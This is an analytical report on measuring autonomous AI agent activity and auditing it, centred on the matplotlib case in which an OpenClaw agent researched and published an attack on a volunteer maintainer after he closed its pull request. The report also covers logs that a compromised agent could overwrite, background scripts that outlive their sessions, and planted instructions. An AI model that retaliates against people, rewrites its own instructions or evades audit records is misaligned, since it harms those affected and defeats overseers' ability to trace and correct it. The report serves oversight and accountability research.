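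Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, using scheduled jobs to start about 400 sessions for each. They were studying personality settings, not timing, but they know what triggered every session. Records like these would allow a better test, because anyone who has them could calculate the coefficient for each agent and check how often it is correct.

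Changes to Moltbook's own instructions are another way to test how much agent activity is unprompted. Agents with the Moltbook skill regularly fetch a file from the forum's server and follow it, so the forum's owners can change what thousands of heartbeats do. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute three large swings in activity to such changes. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a day in early February. A week later, posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the heartbeat file on 1 March.

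A person can tell an agent to post something immediately without relying on that file, so the drop in March suggests that heartbeats had been producing a good part of the posts. I would not estimate an exact share from the drop, because agents were also leaving all the time. Of those with at least five actions, 92.7% were already silent two days before the data ended.

### Six viral episodes

Most headlines about Moltbook came from a handful of topics. For each of six such topics, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the topic was before the shutdown and after the restart.

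| Episode | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
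| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors were classified, and only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous. Four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so one might expect this result even if timing had nothing to do with it.

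The falling shares are not much stronger evidence. Topics go out of fashion on any forum, and tens of thousands of new agents arrived during the period. Li attributes talk of "my human" to the forum's instructions, not to human effort, yet it fell further than Crustafarianism did. Li also treats the sophistication of the first consciousness post as a sign of human writing, but sophistication is a poor guide with current models. About an hour after that post, an agent called Dominus published a post about whether it was conscious. Lewis found that the same account posted two comments 0.43 seconds apart that night, the second 601 characters long. The account was clearly running automatically, though someone could still have ordered the post.

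Li's case against the headlines is more convincing than the percentages. People who shared screenshots of agents founding a religion had no evidence that the agents had done so unprompted, and they had good reason to doubt it. Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. A low coefficient over a long run of posts is still good evidence of a timer. The 54.8% figure, however, measures uneven posting, not the share of agents that people were directing.

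### What a model provider can see

A model provider sees requests to its model rather than forum posts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models.

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

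These figures describe how closely people supervise work they have started. A turn that begins with a typed request is prompted, even if it runs for 45 minutes while the user is away. A heartbeat is unprompted, even if it lasts three seconds and finds nothing. Turns could double in length without changing the number that timers start.

The API data measure this more directly. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. So at least about 27% of the calls probably had no human involved.

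Even this is not a count of unprompted turns. A heartbeat in the user's main session looks much like any other message there, so a classifier could easily mistake it for supervised work. A long job that a person started may also look unprompted if they took no further part in it. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many tool calls.

Some unprompted work is still visible. The groups of tool calls that Claude rated most autonomous included system checks during heartbeats (8.0 out of 10) and monitoring email for urgent business messages (7.5). Both had low risk scores. Anthropic doesn't say how large these groups were, and it has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into a session. If an OpenClaw agent makes six requests overnight, Anthropic may not be able to tell that they belong together, let alone what triggered them.

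Anthropic's later report *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Prompts from users Claude rated as experts in the task led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

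These averages come only from interactive sessions, in which a person writes prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out is "a substantial share of activity" and says measuring it is a priority. Ten actions per prompt is therefore a reasonable figure for someone working with a coding agent, but it does not measure scheduled jobs.

Researchers can also look at the software instead of its activity. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code without running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids the risks of a live test. For an open-source tool, the code would show that a scheduler exists and what it can start, but not how many operators leave it on or how often it starts something.

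### Users, prompts and flat-rate plans

Companies have long measured chatbot use by counting users or prompts. Suppose two people have the same subscription. One sends 30 messages a day and gets 30 replies, or 900 in thirty days. The other asked an agent last year to monitor an inbox and has sent it nothing since. The agent's heartbeat runs 1,440 times in thirty days, and if each turn contains five tool calls in sequence, the model answers six requests per turn, or 8,640 in total. Both people count equally as users, and only the first is active when measured by human messages, but the second accounts for almost ten times as many model requests.

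Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) similarly contrasts a person who sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day with a coding agent that generates thousands of requests. A flat monthly subscription works as long as most people use it at a human pace. Agents exceed that pace, and Anthropic changed its rules for them several times during 2026.

In April the company told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw, according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Subscribers could instead pay for these tools based on usage, and they received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. The Decoder described a basic conflict between flat-rate prices and agents that run nonstop.

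In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools. Zed, which makes a code editor that works with Claude, listed credits of $20 to $200 depending on the plan, starting on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the change that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that use through third-party apps still counted towards subscription limits. Yet in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in another coding tool that such use cost extra per token, and reported that the blogger was paying that way. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, but use of its agent software through a plan login still counted towards the plan's limits.

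The dispute is good evidence that outside agent tools used far more computing power than the flat price allowed for. It is weaker evidence about unprompted activity, because a programmer who types instructions into OpenClaw all day also uses a lot of computing power. Anthropic had other reasons to act. It was short of computing capacity, according to Axios, and OpenClaw's creator had just joined a competitor.

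Anthropic's own always-on agent, Claude Duet, now raises the same issue inside a subscription. It reviews a user's connected accounts every few hours, and these reviews use the same allowance as ordinary conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026). More frequent reviews would use up the allowance faster, so a subscriber could reach the limit after typing very little. Because Duet is its own product, Anthropic can count how many of these turns a timer started, but it would have to guess from the requests for an OpenClaw agent that calls the same model.

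## Finding the person behind an agent: the matplotlib case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Nobody knew who ran the agent, and statistics about thousands of agents could not show whether someone had told this one to do it. Shambaugh (2026) described the incident from his side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and added three more posts under the same title as evidence came in.

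### The closed pull request

Matplotlib's maintainers were receiving so much poor AI-generated code that they had begun to require that every contribution involve a person who could show that they understood the change. The agent's pull request came from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun and replaced one array function with a faster one. According to the blogger DeepakNess, the change was supposed to improve performance by 36%.

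The request addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue". In his second post, Shambaugh explains that he had found this speed-up himself. He spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the change itself would have taken, because he wanted to leave a beginner something to learn on. He closed the request, noting that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors.

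About 30 minutes later, the agent posted a link in the same thread to an article about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior". The article was about 1,100 words long and accused him of prejudice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February and notes that Shambaugh disputed some of the claims. In a second post, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, the agent described going from a code submission to a "full-on public battle" within two hours. It then published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

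About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged it from a human either.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked readers for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to do it from public GitHub records. Shambaugh collected fuller data and reported the result in his third post. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared 8 hours into that period.

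Shambaugh considers the chart good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is good evidence that timers or events started most of the agent's turns, since hardly anyone could sit at a keyboard for 59 hours. But it is much weaker evidence that the agent wrote the article without being told to, because the chart would look the same if the operator had told the agent in the eighth hour to write about Shambaugh.

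The half-hour delay doesn't settle the matter either. A scheduled job that checked for replies every 30 minutes would have found Shambaugh's note in that time, but so would a person following the thread.

Judging by the speed of the writing, a language model almost certainly wrote the text. Typing 1,100 words at 40 words a minute takes 27.5 minutes, which leaves almost no time to research Shambaugh's past work, and a second long post followed soon afterwards. But an operator could have requested the text with a ten-word prompt. Willison (2026), who linked to Shambaugh's first post on the day it appeared, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, and that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

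Shambaugh also looked for patterns in the times of day when the agent was active. Much of its activity was replies to other people, so he concluded that the pattern probably reflected when GitHub's American users were active.

### The operator's account

Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To screen out impostors, he asked the operator to include a unique key in the message and post the same key publicly from one of the agent's accounts. This lets people show that they control an account without giving their name. The test is less reliable for an agent that answers strangers, because an outsider might persuade the agent to post the key.

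Someone came forward as the operator in a statement on the agent's own blog, so the writer at least had access to the blog. Shambaugh reproduces much of the statement in his fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and gave the agent its own accounts. They told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set up and manage its own scheduled jobs for nearly everything, including checking GitHub for mentions and responding to issues. They also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

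By this account, the operator sent the agent messages of five to ten words, asking which code it had fixed or whether the blog had any updates. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional".

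Parts of the operator's account have outside support. The GitHub record is consistent with the scheduled jobs, but it also shows that the agent kept running for six days after the article, which the operator did not explain. The agent's blog carried a copy of its personality file that matched the operator's version except for some missing lines at the end, but the two copies are not independent because the operator could post to that blog. For the same reason, a comment in which the agent wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing until after the incident is not independent evidence. Shambaugh also found that comment confused, because the agent seemed to name itself as its own operator.

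We have only the operator's word that they sent short messages, gave no order and did not read the article beforehand. One line of the statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, even reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the lines around it are denials. But this sentence addresses the central question of whether the operator told the agent what to say, and nobody outside can check it against the original messages.

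If the account is true, the operator caused the article by setting up the blog and the jobs, and gave the agent broad permission to reply in public without asking, but did not intend an attack on anyone.

### Several model providers

The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. It is unclear from Shambaugh's summary whether the operator intended this. People also switch models to save money or get around usage limits.

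At one turn every half hour, the agent would have taken 118 turns in the 59-hour stretch, and three providers with equal shares would each have handled about 39. One provider might have seen the agent read Shambaugh's closing note and another might have seen it search for his earlier work, but neither would have had a reason to connect the two. OpenClaw's developers had no complete record either, because the tool has no central server, as *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes.

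Switching providers does not hide everything, because each request carries much of the context. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md, the file describing the agent's personality, into the prompt on every turn. The request that produced the article should therefore have contained the personality file, the material the agent had gathered on Shambaugh and any recent message from the operator in the same session. One provider may have received nearly all the evidence in a single request. To find that evidence, the provider would need to have kept the request and know which one to look for, and the public does not know which company it was.

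### Competing explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without an order or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it or had a chatbot write it. He divides the 75% into two versions but doesn't say how likely each is. In one, the operator wrote a combative personality file and the attack was a predictable result. In the other, the agent made the file combative through its own edits.

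Most of his evidence counts against the 5% scenario. The unbroken activity, the speed and the prose style would all be unlikely if a person were writing by hand. But they are equally likely whether the operator sent one short order or none, so they don't distinguish the 75% scenario from the 20% one. For the 5% scenario, Shambaugh cites a study that attributed about 54% of activity on Moltbook to humans posing as bots. This appears to be Li's figure for uneven posting, so it is weak evidence for that scenario.

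The remaining evidence is mostly about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour for a troll, and the operator had little reason to expect the story to spread. But the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and had an interest in playing down their part. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists. I would put the chance that the operator ordered the attack somewhat higher than 20%, because so much of the evidence against an order comes from the operator, who would be incriminated by one.

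The personality file gives the best reason to think that no order was necessary. OpenClaw's default version already includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful. MJ Rathbun's version included instructions to have "strong opinions", described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and added "Don't stand down." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's training), and it included an instruction not to be an asshole. An agent following these instructions could reasonably have argued with Shambaugh about the closed request, but the instructions don't explain as easily why it would research him and publish an article about his character.

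The agent could have written some of these lines, since the default file invites it to update the text as it learns who it is. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and that they did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. But the file also told the agent to inform the user of any change, so if the agent had added those lines and followed this rule, the operator should have received a message about it. The line on free speech also misspells "amendment", a mistake more typical of a person than a model. The agent might have copied that line from somewhere, but the operator more likely wrote it.

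Shambaugh favors an explanation that combines the two versions, in which the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed or added others, and nobody watched closely. He also argues that the precise degree of autonomy matters little, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is mostly right for the person under attack, but the degree of autonomy matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next case. A careful review before the agent started could have caught a combative file, but not one that began harmless and changed later.

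### Records that could settle it

Commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), security writer Bruce Schneier's post about the case, Daniel Feenberg wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Several records, including the prompt, would help determine this, and most of them were on the operator's machine.

| Record | What it could show | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of SOUL.md | When each combative line appeared | The operator, if the machine kept old versions |
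| Trigger log and session transcript | Whether a timer or a message started the turn, and which edits the agent made | The operator |
| The operator's messages | Whether they ordered or approved the article | The operator, and perhaps a messaging service |
| The model request behind the article | The full context for that turn | The provider that handled it, if it kept a copy |
| Account and connection records | Who controlled the account | GitHub |
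| Public posts and code changes | When the agent acted | Anyone |

Shambaugh asked to see the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward, but he received only one version. Keeping such a history is not difficult. Bau Lab, for example, has a dashboard of edits to its own agents' files. However, a list of versions may not show who made each change, because an operator and an agent can edit a file through the same user account. One would have to check each change against the transcript to see whether the agent had called a tool to make it.

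The operator could also have altered any of these files before handing them over. Only GitHub and the model providers held records outside the operator's control, and GitHub's would have helped identify the operator but not shown what they told the agent. The operator shut the agent down on 17 February and announced that they would permanently delete the virtual machine. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to preserve the account, so the public evidence is more likely to survive than the private.

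Later accounts of the case are unreliable. Ars Technica withdrew an article about it because AI had fabricated the quotations from Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki wrongly describes the agent's apology to a maintainer as a truce with the design of matplotlib's programming interface.

An experiment could partly make up for the missing records. Researchers could give the published personality file to several models, have them submit code to a private copy of the project, close their pull requests and count how many write an attack in response. If many did, there would be less reason to think the operator ordered the attack in the matplotlib case. But the experiment could not rule out such an order, and outsiders don't know which model to test.

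### Registering agents and their operators

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, a duty on platforms to enforce those rules, and liability for operators. He argued that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame. Ars Technica could apologise and try to regain its readers' trust, but an agent can vanish and return under another name.

Others have made similar proposals. AI Frontiers supports an ID system that would tie an agent's actions to registered records, arguing that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Srinivasan (2026) wants lawmakers to require traceability before harms force courts to improvise. US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a list of software providers through which people could establish human ownership of their agents, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create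 federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill would also have NIST, the US standards agency, find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration status.

The registry in Warner's bill is for sellers of agent software. MJ Rathbun's operator used a free program on a virtual machine, so a list of sellers might not have led anyone to the operator. Shambaugh's proposal would go further by connecting each agent to the person who runs it.

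That connection harms people who have done nothing wrong. Many programmers contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and some have good reasons, such as a hostile government, a stalker or an employer who dislikes side projects. If they had to register under their legal names before using an agent, they would have to give up either the agent or their privacy. A public register would also give angry strangers a name and perhaps an address within minutes. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

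A register could keep operators' names sealed. The public would see a permanent number for each agent, and the registrar would reveal the operator's name only under a court order. This would protect most pseudonymous contributors from strangers, though not from a leak or from a government that controls the registrar. It would also let a project block all of one operator's agents without knowing who the operator was.

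Enforcement is harder, because an operator who plans to harass people can leave the agent unregistered and present it as a human. To catch this, a platform would have to check that accounts presented as human really are, which extends the loss of privacy to people who have never used an agent. A platform can also only check accounts on its own site, so an attacker could still run a downloaded model at home and publish the results elsewhere.

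Disclosure can also count against operators who label their agents. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent because its website identified it as one, and he closed its pull request for that reason. An operator who had hidden this might have received a review. Projects that want operators to label their agents may have to offer something in return, such as a separate queue for agents' contributions, but matplotlib's volunteers were already short of time for reviews.

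A smaller measure would have met Shambaugh's immediate need. He asked the operator to get in touch, without asking for their name, and later asked them to stop the agent. A platform could require every automated account to have a working contact address that forwards messages without revealing who receives them. If an operator ignored those messages, the platform could suspend the account.

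## What agent logs record and what an auditor needs

Most of the records that could have settled the matplotlib case were on a virtual machine that its operator promised to delete. But even an operator who keeps everything and wants to cooperate may be unable to produce a full audit trail, meaning records that let a third party reconstruct what an agent did, why, and on whose authority.

### An email sent at three in the morning

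Suppose the user who told an OpenClaw agent to keep their inbox under control wakes up to find that the agent accepted a plumber's $900 quote at 3 a.m. The user doesn't want the work, but the plumber has already ordered the parts, so they ask an auditor to find out what happened.

The auditor would first look for the trigger, which could have been a heartbeat, the mailbox watcher reacting to the plumber's email, or a message from the user's partner, who shares the agent. The auditor would then look for the instruction the agent relied on, as it stood at 3 a.m. The checklist may contain only an instruction to keep the inbox under control, while a standing order in AGENTS.md lets the agent accept repairs under $1,000. If somebody added that order at nine the next morning, the agent couldn't have relied on it.

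The auditor also needs to know what else the model had read, such as an old memory entry about fixing the boiler before winter. Other necessary details are the tool call, with its exact recipient and text, which credential the agent used, and on whose authority it acted. The auditor needs the result as well, because an agent may report sending an email that bounced.

Several parties hold these records. On a self-hosted installation, the operator's machine holds OpenClaw's audit ledger (a list of events in the gateway's database), along with the transcripts, instruction files and credentials.

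| What the auditor needs | OpenClaw's audit ledger | Other files on the operator's machine | Model provider, if it kept the request | Mail service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the run started | The scheduler's records | The prompt that opened the turn | Nothing |
| Instruction and its version | Nothing | Current files, and any old versions | The wording the model received | Nothing |
| What the model had read | Nothing | The session transcript | The full input | The emails themselves |
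| Tool call | That a tool ran | The arguments, in the transcript | The model's request for the call | The email as sent |
| Credential | Nothing | The stored token or password | Normally nothing | The account, and perhaps the app |
| Whose authority | Sometimes, who started the run | The job's creator and any standing orders | The customer who pays for the model | The account holder |
| Result | An outcome code | The tool's reply | The tool's reply | Whether the email left, and any answer |

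Anthropic has said it has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into a session, even though the provider's column looks the most complete. The provider would also have to find one request among a great many.

If the full input is still available, the auditor can rerun the same turn. They could use a dummy mail tool and run it fifty times with the standing order and fifty times without it. If the agent accepts the quote 45 times with the order and twice without it, the order very probably helped to cause the email. This test works only while the same model is available, and it doesn't show whether the user had permitted the email.

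### Why the mail log names the user

The mail service may record the agent's 3 a.m. email as the user's own. When the user connected the mailbox, they gave the agent a password or an access token for their account. The agent sends it with every request, and the service uses it to identify the account. Nothing in this exchange shows whether a person pressed "Send" or a model produced a tool call.

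Some services also record which registered app holds the token, so an auditor may be able to tell OpenClaw from the user's phone. This record doesn't include the session, the trigger or the instruction. If the agent opens the user's normal webmail page in a browser that is already logged in, the app's name may also be missing.

Ordinary security logs have a similar limitation. OpenAI says they mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and security staff have to work out why. Its coding agent, Codex, can therefore also export users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to monitoring systems.

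An auditor can learn a good deal about why an agent acted from a prompt a person has just typed, but much less from a heartbeat prompt, which is much the same text every half hour. The agent's reason for accepting the quote would have to come from the checklist, the memory files and the mail, so a log of only prompts and tool calls would omit it.

### What OpenClaw's ledger leaves out

OpenClaw's ledger first covered only agent runs and tool actions, but by July 2026 it could also record messages, according to OpenClaw's *Audit history*. By default, it logs the start and end of runs and tool actions. It omits content by design, including prompts, tool arguments, tool results, filenames and command output. An auditor could learn that a run began at 3:00:00 and that a tool finished successfully 41 seconds later. If the agent sent its email from the command line, the entry would show that a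 command ran, but not the address or the text.

Message records are off by default in OpenClaw. An operator can turn them on for direct conversations only or for all conversations, but messages that a plugin sends through its own route may still leave no record. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing".

A month later the software could also record who or what had started a run, according to the August version of OpenClaw's *Audit history*. This feature stays off, even after an upgrade, until the operator enables it and restarts the gateway. OpenClaw names a person only when there is good evidence. A user who logs in with a lasting profile counts as a person, but a paired phone identifies only the device. Anyone who connects with a shared password is unattributed, so if the user's partner had messaged the agent that way, the record would not distinguish the two of them. Runs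 started from the command line on the gateway's own computer are also unattributed, which probably covers much ordinary personal use.

A log should leave a name field empty rather than record the wrong name. OpenClaw applies the same principle to permission, labelling a decision "enforced" only if a check affected whether the action went ahead. It labels message deliveries and completed scheduled jobs "attribution-only", which means that the software observed the event but has no proof that anyone authorised it.

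Human approvals count as enforced. If nobody answered the agent's request for approval, the record could show that the request had expired. If somebody approved it, the auditor would see whether they allowed the action once or always. The receipt (OpenClaw's summary of the decision) leaves out the command and the reviewer's identity but refers to the stored approval. The auditor would have to read that approval to learn exactly what the reviewer agreed to.

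### What remains of a heartbeat

OpenClaw also keeps a task ledger for work that runs outside the main session. According to OpenClaw, the ledger covers sub-agents, isolated automations and operations started from the command line. Runs in the main session, where heartbeats run by default, create no task record. An isolated job that accepted the plumber's quote would appear in the ledger, but a heartbeat that did the same would not. An operator who checked only the ledger might conclude that the agent had done nothing all night.

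A heartbeat should still leave other traces. The audit ledger covers runs and tool actions by default, and OpenClaw doesn't list heartbeats as an exception. The scheduler keeps receipts for its runs, and the heartbeat probably leaves one because it is now a scheduled job. Together, these records could show that the agent was active at 3 a.m. and used a tool.

Among the local records, only the session transcript would normally contain the email's text and what the model had read. But some versions of OpenClaw remove a heartbeat turn from the transcript if the agent ends it with HEARTBEAT_OK, which means that nothing needs attention. If the agent accepted the quote and then ended the turn this way, the software could delete the most useful evidence. The auditor would have to get the email's text from the mail service and hope that the model provider had kept the rest.

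The records also expire. Queries to the audit ledger return nothing older than 30 days, and the identity records have the same limit. If a dispute starts when the plumber's invoice arrives six weeks later, neither will be available. OpenClaw advises anyone who needs a complete archive to send the data to an external system.

### Logs that nobody can rewrite

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) compares OpenClaw's source code, as of 5 March, with four requirements: isolation by the operating system, an independent check on tool calls, narrow permissions between agents, and an audit log that nobody can alter. OpenClaw met none of them fully. Ge rated its logging "Partial" because the logs were in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. Ge inferred this risk from the code and did not report an agent actually doing so.

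The ledger has since made the records easier to search, and the August release added the identity records and links between agents and their sub-agents. But the database is still on the operator's machine, where an agent with unrestricted command-line access could probably change it, just as it could have changed the old files. The software also deletes old rows. Ge's standard requires the arguments and return value of every tool call, which OpenClaw leaves out to protect privacy. The rating would probably still be "Partial" on those criteria.

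Ge's remedy is an append-only log, which lets software add records but not change existing ones. For production use, Ge suggests sending each record to a separate logging service whose storage blocks deletions. A compromised agent could then add a misleading entry but not remove the old one.

A method that needs fewer resources is to chain the records together with hashes, the short fingerprints that OpenClaw also uses to detect changes to MEMORY.md. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. To hide the change, they would have to update the hash in every later record. An operator who controls the machine can do that in seconds, so someone else has to hold a recent hash. Sending the latest hash to a third party each night would be enough to expose any later change to the records it covers, without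 revealing their content.

Logs that an operator controls are good evidence when the operator has no reason to alter them, or when they incriminate the operator. They are poor evidence in a dispute like the one with the plumber, where the user would benefit if a standing order went missing. Constellation Network's *Your Agent Ran All Night. Do You Know What It Did?* therefore goes too far in arguing that "logs you control are not evidence". The company is promoting its own audit plugin for OpenClaw.

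An append-only log can still be missing events that the software never recorded. OpenClaw queues records and lets the agent continue without waiting for them to be stored, so a crash or a full queue can lose them. A stricter design would store the record before allowing the tool call, but then a fault in the logging system would also stop the agent. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that makes payments, but it seems excessive for one that sorts newsletters.

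An unalterable log also wouldn't have helped much in the matplotlib case if the operator had kept the only copy. Shambaugh could have checked any transcript the operator chose to show him against a hash stored elsewhere, but he couldn't have used the hash to recover a transcript from a deleted machine.

### Following a request through sub-agents

A sub-agent may have accepted the plumber's quote. The agent triggered by the heartbeat might have found the plumber's email and started the sub-agent to compare the price with earlier invoices, and the sub-agent might then have replied to accept. In that case, the auditor would find that the sub-agent's only instruction came from another model.

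OpenClaw assigns an execution ID to each turn it admits. When identity recording is on, a sub-agent gets its own record with a link to the parent's, so an auditor can follow the links back to the heartbeat. The sub-agent's record also notes which policies could have limited its authority. If the link to the parent is missing, OpenClaw marks it as missing and does not reconstruct it from timestamps.

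Several executions can share one of the older run IDs. When an auditor searches for such an ID, OpenClaw lists up to 50 matching executions, and the auditor has to choose one. If OpenClaw opened the latest automatically, the auditor could end up examining the 3:30 heartbeat when the email came from the 3:00 heartbeat.

The chain of records can have a gap when OpenClaw hands work to an agent running in an outside program. OpenClaw can record that it submitted the prompt, but it can record the other program's actions only if that program reports them. The same gap occurs when a server command starts a script that keeps running. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, Ash's two background scripts would have been hard to trace through these records because they kept running after the turns that created them ended.

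Parent links also don't capture influence through memory. If the note about the boiler came from a conversation in September, no parent link connects the 3 a.m. heartbeat to that conversation, even though the note may have determined what the agent did. OpenClaw partly fills this gap by keeping a record of the sessions a memory entry came from when the dreaming process merges or replaces the entry. The software maintains these links itself, so the model cannot invent a source for a memory. The links don't cover entries that someone typed directly into the file, and they can miss paraphrases.

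### Giving the agent its own account

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for AI agents, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier lets outsiders tell one agent from another and from a person. Giving an agent its own accounts is a simple way to get some of this today. The password-manager company 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a laptop and became alarmed by how much it could reach. The customer then set it up "as if it were a new hire", on a separate Mac mini with its own email address and 1Password account.

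If the 3 a.m. email had come from such an address, the mail log would have separated the agent's messages from the user's, and the plumber might have asked whether a person had approved the work. The user could also have suspended the agent's account without losing access to their own. But separate accounts suit an agent with its own job better than one that stands in for its user. An agent that manages somebody's inbox needs access to that inbox, and replies from an unfamiliar address may confuse the people who get them.

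The version of Claude that customers can tag in Slack has its own accounts. According to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, the agent posts in Slack channels under its own name, and its code changes link back to the Slack conversation that led to them. In other connected services, it uses accounts that the customer's administrators create for it, so each service's log lists its actions separately from any employee's. These logs are outside the agent's own software, so they are harder for a faulty agent to rewrite.

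The arrangement identifies the agent much better than the person who gave it the task. Anthropic says there is no log of every task and who asked for it. If twelve employees use the same agent to update customer records, the records service may show twelve updates by one service account. An administrator can see who set up a scheduled routine, but that person may not have written the message that caused a particular update. For code, the link to the Slack conversation usually shows who made the request, but for the other services somebody has to match times and messages by hand.

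Some customers can also download an hourly record of Claude's network requests. The record omits traffic to Git and to tools connected through MCP, a common protocol for linking models to other software. Much of an agent's work may go through those two routes, so the download is a poor substitute for the services' own logs.

### Signed delegation

An account can identify an agent, but it doesn't prove that anyone authorized the agent to act for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many access tokens and "Sign in with" buttons, so that credentials can identify both the agent and the user who delegated authority to it.

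In the plumber example, the user would first log in and approve a delegation. The login service would then issue a credential, signed with its private key, allowing this agent to send email for this user until 31 March, perhaps only to people already in the address book. The agent would present the credential with each request, and the mail service would check the signature, the date and the limits before sending anything. The log could then record the user, the agent and the delegation, and anyone with the matching public key could check that nobody had altered the terms.

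This would make it much easier to establish whose authority the email carried. It would also show whether the delegation had expired, which an ordinary password cannot do. But if the credential renews itself, as a self-renewing token does, a signature from January may still be the only evidence of permission in March. The same problem would apply to OpenClaw's captured authority, which limits a job's tools to those recorded when someone created or reauthorised the job.

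The signature also covers only the terms that someone wrote down. An agent with the permission "may send email", or even "may send email to the plumber", could accept a $900 quote. A $200 limit on commitments would be more useful, but the mail service would have to interpret each email to enforce it. A payment service could enforce such a limit easily because every payment includes an amount. Signed delegation therefore looks more promising for payments, bookings and file access than for free text.

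An auditor can't tell from a valid signature why the agent acted. If a planted instruction causes an agent to send an email within its permissions, the delegation is as genuine as it would be for an email the user wanted. An agent that can read the private key may be able to issue itself new permissions, so the key must be kept where the agent can't reach it. Each handover to a sub-agent needs another credential with the same or narrower limits, and the outside service has to check the whole chain.

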